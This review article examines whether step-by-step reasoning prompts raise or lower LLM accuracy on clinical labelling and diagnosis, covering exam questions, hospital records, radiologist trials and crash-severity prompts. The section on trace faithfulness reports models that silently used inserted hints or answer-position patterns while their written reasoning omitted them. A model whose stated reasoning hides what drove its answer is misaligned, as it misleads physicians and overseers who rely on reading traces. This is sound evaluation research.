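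*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same 87 tasks, found that among large models released in 2025, those that wrote longer replies scored higher on English classification tasks. This is weak evidence that length itself helps, because the models with the longest replies mostly had built-in reasoning and differed from the rest in many other ways.

### What went wrong in the traces

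Within a single model, losses were larger on items with longer traces. For each of four models, Wu and colleagues sorted each task's items by the number of words in the trace, split them into ten equal groups, and scored both prompts on the same items in each group. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% in the groups with short traces to 15% in those with long ones. For Me-LLaMA-70B, a model with extra medical training, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

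Using the same items for both prompts only partly controls for difficulty. Direct scores also fell somewhat as traces got longer, so the long-trace items were probably harder. A loss of 3 points is 5% of a score of 60 but 10% of a score of 30, so a constant loss in points would look like a growing one in percentage terms. It is also unclear whether longer traces cause the errors, because a model that misunderstands a record may write more as a result. Capping trace length would test this directly.

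A second analysis measured whether the trace stuck to the record. A program called cTAKES extracted the medical concepts from each record and from each trace, treating different names for the same condition as one concept. Wu and colleagues then computed two ratios:

> overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either
>
> coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the record

Suppose a record mentions ten concepts and the trace mentions eight, six of which also appear in the record. The overlap is 6 / 12 = 50% and the coverage is 6 / 10 = 60%. Many mentions of diseases that the patient doesn't have would lower the overlap, and leaving out half of the record would lower the coverage.

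The reasoning prompt lost the least accuracy where both ratios were high. This fits the idea that traces do harm when they stray from the patient's case, but the direct prompt also scored better on those items, so they were probably easier. The result also qualifies the finding about length. A longer trace can cover more of the record, so extra words may do little harm if they are about the record's contents.

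Traces that ended in a wrong answer contained more numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests, such as "plt" for platelet count, while those that ended in a right answer contained more names of diseases and treatments. This difference hints at why the reasoning fails, but the tasks that involve numbers may simply be harder.

Finally, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model check traces for three kinds of error. A hallucination is a claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports, an omission leaves out an important fact from the record, and an incomplete trace breaks off or doesn't justify its answer. The traces came from three tasks, one on predicting death in hospital and two on diagnosis. The last column below adds each model's loss across all 87 tasks:

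| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incompleteness | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 |

Wu and colleagues name hallucination and omission as the main ways that reasoning fails. But almost all the omissions come from Me-LLaMA, and error rates don't correspond to losses in accuracy. GPT-4o hallucinated a third as often as Qwen2.5-72B but lost more accuracy. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of the errors flagged by o3 agreed with at least 97% of them. One recurring error was treating a patient's past condition as current. Models may make this mistake just as often when they answer directly, but a direct answer has no reasoning trace to check.

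### More false alarms in a yes/no task

A cleaner test of classification comes from Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*. The syndromes are lasting illnesses that follow an infection, such as long COVID. Models read 994 abstracts of medical papers and had to decide whether each one reported a link between a given pathogen and a given disease. About 30% did. These are some of the results, with the models that have built-in reasoning in the last two rows:

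| Model | Recall, direct | Recall, reasoning prompt | False positive rate, direct | False positive rate, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 82% | 92% | 19% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79% | 86% | 17% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 99% | 44% | 74% |
| QwQ-32B | 79% | 87% | 37% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 97% | 82% | 77% | 37% |

The three ordinary models answered "yes" far more often after reasoning. Khalid and colleagues had found the abstracts by searching for pathogen-disease pairs, so most mention both. A model that writes at length about two things in the same text will probably find some connection between them.

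With the reasoning prompt, Mistral-Small found about 30 more true links but raised about 230 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss is nearly eight times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true in a first screening of the literature, where a person checks the results, but an operator could also get more "yes" answers from a direct prompt by telling the model to flag doubtful cases.

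Formatting failures were again part of the problem. Under the reasoning prompt, Qwen2.5-72B gave an unusable reply to 26% of the abstracts, compared with 1% under the direct prompt. Sometimes it printed a Python function instead of a label. The table leaves out these replies, so it understates the problem. The labels are also noisy (a second annotator agreed with the first on only 75% of a sample), but this noise can't explain why the false positive rate more than doubles.

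### An exam question and the wrong antidote

Medical exam questions are cleaner than hospital notes, so they show whether reasoning still lowers accuracy when the text is clear. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the small version of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell from 47.6% with a direct prompt to 41.9% with "Think step by step".

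They also published the counts that a paired comparison needs:

| | Reasoning right | Reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 1,511 | 750 |
| Direct wrong | 512 | 1,410 |

Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 points. (The counts imply accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, which differ from the headline figures, but the gap is the same.) McNemar's test gives

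> χ² = (750 − 512)² / (750 + 512) = 56,644 / 1,262 ≈ 44.9

which is far above the 3.84 needed for significance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a hundred billion tries. The counts also show how much the average conceals. Reasoning changed whether the answer was right on 1,262 questions, or 30% of the exam, to produce a difference of under 6 points.

Some of the new errors would be dangerous in practice. One question concerned poisoning by organophosphates, a group of chemicals that includes many pesticides. They block the enzyme that clears a signalling chemical from the gaps between nerves and muscles. The model's trace contained the correct diagnosis and antidote, atropine, but continued and ended with neostigmine, which blocks the same enzyme and would make the patient worse. On a question about acute gout, the direct prompt produced the right drug, colchicine.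 The reasoning trace also described colchicine as effective, but then covered its side effects at length and ended with allopurinol, which doctors use to prevent later attacks.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's set-up probably inflated the accuracy loss they attribute to long deliberation. They cut every reply off after 256 tokens, and their script took the first valid letter it found as the answer. In one published example, about a baby with thrush, the trace goes through the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", which it describes as rare in children. It reaches the limit while discussing option B. The script recorded A, although the model may never have chosen it. Answers recorded as "A" rose from 46% with the direct prompt to 52% with reasoning, which is consistent with this kind of misreading, and A was correct only 32% of the time. Few replies to either prompt lacked a readable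 letter, but that measure doesn't detect letters read from the wrong place.

Other results in the study are also reason for caution. Accuracy fell to 27.3%, barely above guessing, when Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled the options, yet it averaged 45.1% over four orderings of 1,000 questions in a separate experiment. The organophosphate and gout traces show that reasoning can lead this model to abandon a right answer, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

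The best results came from comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D as its next token and taking the highest, without generating any text. This method scored 51.8%, about 4 points above the direct prompt. It also gives a probability for each option, so an operator could set a threshold for a dangerous class.

A study of more models suggests that large losses are uncommon on exam questions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with direct answers for nine open-weight models on four medical question sets. The median difference was −0.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7, while the three strongest models stayed within a point of their direct scores.

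Xu and colleagues then altered the traces, for instance by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and had the models continue from there. For 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. They also edited the questions, for instance changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", after which Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form. Across the models, the trace mentioned the new detail in only about a tenth of such cases. They conclude that the written reasoning is mostly decoration. That may go too far, because a model can recover from one damaged step if the rest of the trace is sound. Still, a doctor who reads such a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer is likely to be misled.

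### Rules and examples

None of these reasoning prompts gave the model any knowledge that it lacked. The team behind the 87 clinical tasks did test one kind of addition, worked examples, though without asking for reasoning as well. In *BRIDGE*, Wu and colleagues put five randomly chosen examples before each item, and 91 of 95 models improved. For the three models above, the gains were much larger than the losses from reasoning:

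| Model | Direct | Generic reasoning | Direct + examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |

The results have no column for examples with reasoning, so they can't show whether a model reasons better after seeing how the annotators label. The examples also teach the required format, which matters a great deal in this benchmark. Tasks that extract facts in a set structure benefited substantially.

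Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma with and without worked examples, and with and without reasoning. The direct prompt, which used neither, was the most accurate at 47.6%. Reasoning alone lowered accuracy to 41.9%. Three worked examples alone lowered it to 35.7%, with the model answering "A" to 76% of the questions. Adding reasoning to the examples raised accuracy to 40.8%. The interaction is therefore positive (40.8 − 35.7 − 41.9 + 47.6 = +10.8 points), but only because reasoning recovered some of the accuracy lost to the examples.

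Examples also lowered the scores of most ordinary models in Khalid and colleagues' yes/no task. The exceptions were models with built-in reasoning. QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) rose from 71% with no examples to 81% with six. Perhaps reasoning models infer what the examples have in common, while the others copy their surface features.

Written rules are a more direct way to supply knowledge. Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, compared them with reasoning and examples on five clinical tasks. Two of the five involve choosing a label. One asks what an abbreviation means in context, and the other asks whether a patient is taking a drug. The accuracies were:

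| Task and model | Plain | Rules | Reasoning | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation, GPT-3.5 | 88% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| Abbreviation, Gemini | 76% | 75% | 72% | 67% |
| Abbreviation, LLaMA-2 | 88% | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| Drug status, GPT-3.5 | 76% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| Drug status, Gemini | 67% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| Drug status, LLaMA-2 | 58% | 64% | 52% | 42% |

Rules beat examples in five of the six rows and tied in the other. They also beat reasoning in five rows, but they beat the plain prompt in only two. Reasoning beat the plain prompt in one. The highest score, GPT-3.5's 96% with rules, comes from 55 notes, so its lead over reasoning amounts to about three notes. Sivarajkumar and colleagues also revised their prompts after looking at the results, which tends to inflate the score of whichever prompt they worked on most. Some of their rules contain little medical knowledge,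 such as the rule that an abbreviation usually appears in capitals. The models are now several generations old, and the study is best read as an early sign that the choice of which knowledge to add matters more than the decision to add some.

The more recent *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a search of patient records for diarrhoea in people taking a drug for a rare neurological disorder. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the records using several prompts that set different thresholds for how severe the diarrhoea had to be. Accuracy rose with the threshold, reaching 84.2% with the prompt that asked for severe diarrhoea. That prompt also led on every other headline measure except recall, the share of true cases found. Its precision of 71% and F1 of 0.67 imply a recall of only about 64%. The stricter definition brought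 the model's labels closer to the annotators', but a safety monitor might prefer a looser one that misses fewer patients.

### Models from 2026

For current models, the more useful comparison is between built-in reasoning switched on and off. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, made it with Qwen 3.8 Flash. The model read a patient's record and judged whether the patient met each condition in a list, such as the criteria for joining a drug trial. It could also answer that the record didn't contain enough information. The macro-F1 scores on three datasets were:

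| Dataset | Conditions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 774 | 67.7 | 70.1 | +2.4 (−1.5 to +6.7) |
| MIMIC-III | 322 | 53.1 | 56.0 | +3.0 (−1.6 to +7.4) |
| MIMIC-IV | 952 | 82.7 | 79.8 | −2.9 (−6.1 to +0.1) |

All three intervals include zero, so these data are compatible with a modest gain, a modest loss or no effect. Reasoning made the typical job take 2.3 to 4.3 times as long.

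Reasoning slightly lowered macro-F1 on MIMIC-IV, even though the model got one more condition right overall. The score fell because the model got five fewer right among just 30 conditions whose true label was "not enough information". On TrialGPT, it got 19 more right overall but six fewer with this label. In a hospital, "not enough information" is often the safest answer, because it prompts someone to check.

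*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found a similar readiness to commit to an answer in a test that gave models evidence about a patient bit by bit and let them choose when to submit a diagnosis. With built-in reasoning on, seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, submitted too early in 94 to 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell for six of them.

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) tested whether the rule of thumb from arithmetic, that reasoning helps on questions that need several steps, holds for health records. It used 301 questions that took between one and four steps to answer. Without extended thinking, accuracy fell from 30.6% on one-step questions to 17.6% on four-step ones, and it also fell with extended thinking. A pilot on 22 three-step questions had suggested that chain-of-thought would add 9 percentage points, a difference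 of only two questions. In the full test, extended thinking slightly lowered accuracy on three-step questions and raised it on one-, two- and four-step questions.

Reasoning works better when the answer is advice instead of a label. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.9 points higher with thinking than without on the hard version and 4.1 points higher on the professional version. After separate thinking and non-thinking models were trained further on medicine, the gaps widened to 9.6 and 9.0 points. On four multiple-choice tests, the same training changed the thinking model's scores by less than 0.3 points, while the non-thinking model gained up to 2.5.

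## Diagnosis: prompts modelled on physicians' reasoning

Telling a model to "think step by step" leaves it to choose the steps, and on medical text this often lowers accuracy. Medical students learn particular methods for reaching a diagnosis, such as listing the possible diseases and then ruling them out. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model reasons better when its prompt names one of these methods. They compared four prompts modelled on physicians' methods with a generic request to reason, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

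### Five prompts for the same cases

The questions came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. Savage and colleagues kept only those that ask for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so the model had to name the disease itself. They developed the prompts on 95 questions and tested them on another 518.

Each prompt consisted of a one-sentence instruction and two solved cases. In one case, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless and drowsy shortly after hip surgery and has petechiae, which are tiny bleeds under the skin. She has a fat embolism, meaning that fat from her bone marrow has entered the blood and blocked small vessels. All five prompts used the same two cases, but the instruction and the written solution differed:

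- Generic: deduce the answer step by step. The solution notes the surgery, the petechiae and the new need for oxygen, then names fat embolism.
- Differential diagnosis: list the possible diseases, then narrow the list. The solution names six candidates, including a blood clot in the lung and a heart attack, and chooses fat embolism because of the petechiae.
- Intuitive: match the findings to a disease that doctors associate with them. The solution lists four findings that together suggest fat embolism.
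- Analytic: reason from the mechanisms of the body. The solution explains how surgery on a large bone releases marrow fat and how the fat causes each symptom.
- Bayesian: start with a prior probability and update it with each finding.

Bayesian updating follows a simple rule:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a finding is among patients with the disease than among those without it. The solved case of fat embolism starts with a probability of 0.05%, which rises to 5% with the petechiae, 10% with the confusion and 60% with the surgery. These jumps imply likelihood ratios of about 105, 2 and 13.5, and the prompt gives no source for any of them. In the other solved case, the last update gives the probability of a heart attack, although the conclusion is Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack.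 A model can imitate these examples by putting percentages between its sentences, without doing Bayesian inference.

The generic prompt is also not fully generic, because its solved cases contain medical reasoning. Its solutions are very similar to those in the intuitive prompt, so the two prompts barely differ. The experiment mainly tests whether naming and illustrating a clinical method helps a model already given two medical examples.

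### Worse for GPT-3.5, no clear change for GPT-4

The accuracies, with differences from the generic prompt in points, were:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Difference (interval) | GPT-4 | Difference (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 46% | | 76% | |
| Intuitive | 48% | +1.7 (−2.5 to +5.9) | 77% | +0.8 (−3.6 to +5.2) |
| Analytic | 40% | −6.0 (−11 to −1.5) | 78% | +1.6 (−2.4 to +5.6) |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | −8.9 (−14 to −3.4) | 78% | +2.2 (−2.3 to +6.7) |
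| Bayesian | 42% | −4.4 (−9.1 to +0.2) | 72% | −3.4 (−9.1 to +1.2) |

Savage and colleagues used McNemar's test and required a p-value below 0.0125 because they made four comparisons per model. By that standard, the analytic and differential diagnosis prompts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, and no clinical prompt changed GPT-4's.

GPT-4 was also tested on about 300 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are difficult teaching cases. It diagnosed 34% correctly with the differential diagnosis prompt, its best on the exam questions, and 38% with the generic prompt, a deficit of 4.2 points (interval −11.4 to +2.1). On the exam questions, the differential diagnosis prompt had led by 2.2 points. Both differences are probably mostly noise. Choosing the best of four similar scores also tends to pick a prompt that was lucky on the first test.

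The methods may still help GPT-4. The interval for differential diagnosis on the exam questions includes a gain of 6.7 points, which hospitals would want. But the results rule out the large improvement that one might expect from teaching a novice to reason like an expert.

### What the experiment leaves open

GPT-3.5 scored only 31% with a direct prompt, 15 points below the generic reasoning prompt. The gap can't all be credited to reasoning, because the reasoning prompts also included two solved cases and the direct prompt had none. Savage and colleagues also applied self-consistency to GPT-3.5's reasoning prompts, so majority voting contributed as well. They report no result for a direct prompt with the same two cases and only their diagnoses, which would have shown how much the examples contributed. They also report no direct-prompt score for GPT-4, so we can't tell whether it needed to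 reason.

The prompts' wording was revised by trial and error on GPT-3.5. The analytic and differential diagnosis prompts still lost on that model despite this tuning, which makes the result more convincing. GPT-4's flat scores are less conclusive, because prompts tuned to it might have done better.

During this tuning, Savage and colleagues found that prompts worked better if they asked for step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps. Accordingly, each final clinical prompt only names a method and illustrates it with two solutions of a few sentences each. A hospital protocol that lists which questions to ask and which findings exclude a disease would supply much more knowledge, so these results are weak evidence about how a model would use one.

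The task also only approximates classification, because the model could name any disease instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. Two physicians who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer decided whether it matched the correct diagnosis. They agreed on 97% of GPT-3.5's answers and 99% of GPT-4's, so grading error is a minor worry. But without fixed classes, recall and false positive rates can't be calculated for particular diseases. Every wrong answer also lowers the score equally, whether the model missed a heart attack or a harmless rash.

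### Why GPT-4 didn't benefit

Savage and colleagues offer three explanations. GPT-4 may work so differently from a physician that physicians' methods don't help it. It may reach a diagnosis first and then justify it in whatever style the prompt specifies. Or it may already get as much from the case descriptions as anyone could, so a better method couldn't improve its results.

I find the last of these hard to reconcile with the journal cases, where GPT-4 was wrong more than 60% of the time and the differential diagnosis prompt still didn't help.

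Some of those descriptions may lack the information needed to settle the diagnosis, but probably not most of them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict that the style of the trace makes little difference.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, later found a small gain from a diagnostic prompt based on Savage and colleagues' work. They scored GPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses for 560 short patient notes against lists written by physicians, which averaged 4.6 diagnoses per note. The diagnostic prompt beat a generic one by about 1.3 points. Self-consistency, which here took a vote across five reasoning traces, beat the generic prompt by 3.2 points, so voting, which adds no medical knowledge, helped more than the clinical method.

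Zhou and colleagues' own system did better still, at 53.3% against 47.2% for self-consistency. One copy of the model proposes diagnoses, and a second recalls the typical symptoms of each. A third compares those symptoms with the patient's and sends back any diagnosis with fewer than three supporting findings, for up to five rounds. This is much closer to a real procedure than a prompt that only names a method. It can also use more computation than self-consistency with five votes, which may explain part of its lead.

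There is little evidence from real patients on models with built-in reasoning. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports results for seven models on 47 hospital admission records. DeepSeek-R1, which has built-in reasoning, earned full marks on 30 records, compared with 28 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot earned full marks on 30 with reasoning and 21 without. The differences across the seven models weren't significant (p = 0.14).

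### A structured prompt that did help

Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, got a better result by changing what the model did before it started to diagnose. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the text of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and compared three conditions:

- Baseline: the model reasons step by step from the case to a most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.
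- Two-step: the model first sorts the case into categories such as medical history, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings. It then reasons as in the baseline, with both the case and its own summary in view.
- Summary only: the model reasons from that summary in a new session, without the original case.

| Condition | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|---|
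| Baseline | 182 (56.5%) | 214 (66.5%) |
| Two-step | 195 (60.6%) | 227 (70.5%) |
| Summary only | 181 (56.2%) | 211 (65.5%) |

For the first diagnosis, the two-step prompt got 27 cases right that the baseline got wrong, and lost 14 that the baseline got right. McNemar's test gives

> χ² = (27 − 14)² / (27 + 14) = 169 / 41 ≈ 4.1

which just passes the threshold of 3.84 (p = 0.042). The exact coin-toss version of the test gives about 0.06, so the result is borderline. The result for the top three is firmer, with 18 cases gained and 5 lost, and an exact p-value of about 0.01.

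In one of the gained cases, a patient with a recurrent rash developed neurological symptoms, and a skin biopsy had found a condition typical of Sweet's syndrome. In the baseline trace, the model attributed the rash to Behçet's disease, another inflammatory disorder, and never considered Sweet's. After the two-step prompt, it diagnosed the neurological form of Sweet's and ranked Behçet's second because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers. When given only the summary, it diagnosed Behçet's again.

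Sonoda and colleagues call this "structured clinical reasoning", but the added step only makes the model reorganise the case under the headings of an ordinary patient record. It supplies no medical facts or rules for telling diseases apart. Reorganisation can't fully explain the improvement, because the model did no better than the baseline when it had only the summary. It needed the original case as well. Perhaps the summary helped the model use details it would otherwise have missed, while the original kept details that the summary lost. Or going over the case twice may help regardless of the headings. Asking the model to restate each case in free prose before diagnosing it would distinguish these possibilities.

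*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* provides some support for the headings. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the ten models tested, and it did best when it received structured findings together with clinical information. A much smaller change to the prompt can also matter. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Sonoda and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 322 quiz cases and changed only the stated setting. They report that accuracy rose when the prompt correctly described the cases as a journal quiz and fell when it wrongly placed them in primary care. Journal quizzes favour rare diseases, so the correct setting provides real information about which diagnoses are likely, unlike the invented percentages in the Bayesian prompt.

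### Using the trace to catch wrong diagnoses

Even if clinical prompts don't raise accuracy, a trace in a familiar format might help a physician decide whether to trust the label. Savage and colleagues regard this as the main promise of their results. To test it, two physicians read the first 100 traces that GPT-4 wrote with the differential diagnosis prompt, without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false statements or faulty logic in 65% of the traces that led to wrong answers and 18% of those that led to right ones.

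As a classifier for wrong answers, this check has a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 18%. GPT-4's overall accuracy with this prompt was 78%. At that rate, 22 of the 100 answers would be wrong, and the physicians would flag about 14 of them, along with about 14 of the 78 right answers. About 8 of the 72 answers they accepted would be wrong. Reading the traces would therefore cut the error rate among accepted answers from 22% to 11%, but 28 cases would need another look.

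However, one of the published figures must be wrong. Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.11 errors per trace for correct answers, but if 18% of those traces contain at least one error, the average must be at least 0.18. The check could therefore be somewhat better than these estimates suggest.

Unlike these reviewers, a physician on a ward can see the patient and has an opinion before reading anything the model wrote. The practical test is whether the model's reasoning improves that physician's final diagnosis.

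### An experiment with 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran that test with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases, which had a short description and one or two scans. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice included any mistakes the model had made.

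| Advice | Radiologists | Advice correct | Gain over no advice, points | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 30 | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) | 30% |

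The ranges in the last column cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Step-by-step reasoning beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the ranked list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004).

Part of this advantage comes from more accurate advice. The step-by-step prompt produced the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases and the plain prompt in 15. That one extra case would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point gap. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the advantage remained (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the ranked list. These percentages are consistent with a subset of eight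 cases, mostly easy ones, so this check could easily have missed a real effect.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. It may have helped compared with the ranked list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in those two groups. The difference was clearer when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained mistakes. Radiologists followed 94% of that advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 81% when it came in the plain format. The reasoning seems to have persuaded radiologists more than it helped them check the advice, and this helped because the diagnoses were right. However, the advice was wrong on different cases in each format, so all these comparisons are confounded.

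The ranked list is the format closest to what physicians learn, and it had the worst results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five options may stop a reader from considering others. GPT-4's list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, but radiologists still tended to follow the model's first choice when it was wrong.

What physicians have seen before also affects how readily they accept a wrong label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. According to the review, wrong suggestions later cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

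In the brain MRI study, DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis and reasoning made radiologists faster and more accurate, and junior readers benefited most. The radiologists received both together, so the diagnosis alone might have helped them as much. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning.

### Whether the trace shows what caused the label

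A trace can help a reader without describing how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a trace faithful if it identifies all the factors causally important to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Under this definition, a textbook argument for the right diagnosis is unfaithful if the model reached that diagnosis by recognising the case from its training data.

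In one experiment, researchers arranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then chose that letter more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it was wrong for the new question. The traces contained long justifications for the chosen options but no mention of the pattern. In another experiment, researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

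Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the trace faithfully describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, which they also checked by hand.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful, because any short text leaves things out. When they allowed models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the trace even if the trace never mentions it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that even a moderate rate of unfaithful traces is dangerous where people rely on the traces.

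A more direct approach is to damage the trace and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model then answers incorrectly, its answer probably depended on the written steps. If it still answers correctly, it either ignored the error or corrected it.

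With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the inserted error led to a wrong answer in 4% of attempts on grade-school arithmetic, 22% on academic exam questions and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Among the exam subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for obscure global facts, with clinical knowledge at 18.4% and anatomy at 25.0%. In general, the harder a subject was for the model, the more its answer depended on the trace. The errors led to wrong answers more often with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model on these tests, and seldom did so with a small model that has built-in reasoning.

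These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they wouldn't have written the inserted errors themselves. Still, the pattern may explain Savage and colleagues' results. The exam questions were hard for GPT-3.5, so changing how it reasoned could change its answers, and its scores ranged from 38% to 48%. The questions were easier for GPT-4, and its diagnosis may often have been determined before it wrote anything. This supports the idea that GPT-4 was justifying its answers after the fact, at least on the exam questions. It also fits a finding in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) that correct clinical answers often depend less on their reasoning traces than incorrect ones do.

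Other medical tests have produced similar results. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps from reasoning traces on multiple-choice questions and found that only about a tenth of the steps affected the answer on their own. Removing a step improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. However, a model may have several ways to reach the same answer, so a step can contribute even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

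Xu and colleagues found that damaging medical traces rarely changed accuracy. They call a trace decorative if it doesn't drive the answer. A decorative trace may still accurately describe what did drive the answer, and it can help a reader check that answer. Even if a trace is unfaithful, a physician can compare the findings it cites with the patient's record, and can reject the diagnosis if the argument for it is medically false.

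Faithfulness matters when the physician wants to know whether something improper influenced the label. Xu and colleagues changed details of medical questions, such as the patient's age or sex, and asked two clinicians to review 75 cases where the answer changed. Both clinicians judged 10 of the changes harmful. In one, a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, was reclassified from urgent to non-urgent after demographic details were changed. A physician reading a single trace might find nothing wrong, but running the case again with a different age or sex would reveal the problem.

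## Road crash severity: reasoning compared with reworded labels

Few of the medical experiments tested the same addition to a prompt both with and without reasoning. In *Leveraging Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought and Prompt Engineering*, Zhen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested prompts about road crashes with and without an addition, and each version with and without reasoning. They gave three models a description of each crash and asked whether it had killed someone, seriously injured someone or done less harm. They describe their prompts as "domain-informed", but the addition only renames one label and contains no knowledge of road safety.

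### Four prompts for 150 crashes

The records come from Victoria, Australia, and cover 2006 to 2020. Each describes a vehicle in a crash, with details such as the speed limit, the weather, and the driver's age and seat belt use. Zhen and colleagues used a template to turn these details into a short narrative. Of the 292,110 records, 68% involve minor or no injuries, 31% serious injuries and 1.6% a death. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which are now several generations old, on 50 randomly drawn records from each severity class.

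All four prompts told the model that it was a professional road safety engineer and listed three labels. They differed in two respects:

- Reasoning: the direct prompt allowed only the label in the reply, while the reasoning prompt asked for "the potential reason" for the crash and then the label.
- Rewording: two of the four prompts replaced "Fatal accident" with "Serious accident with potentially fatal outcomes".

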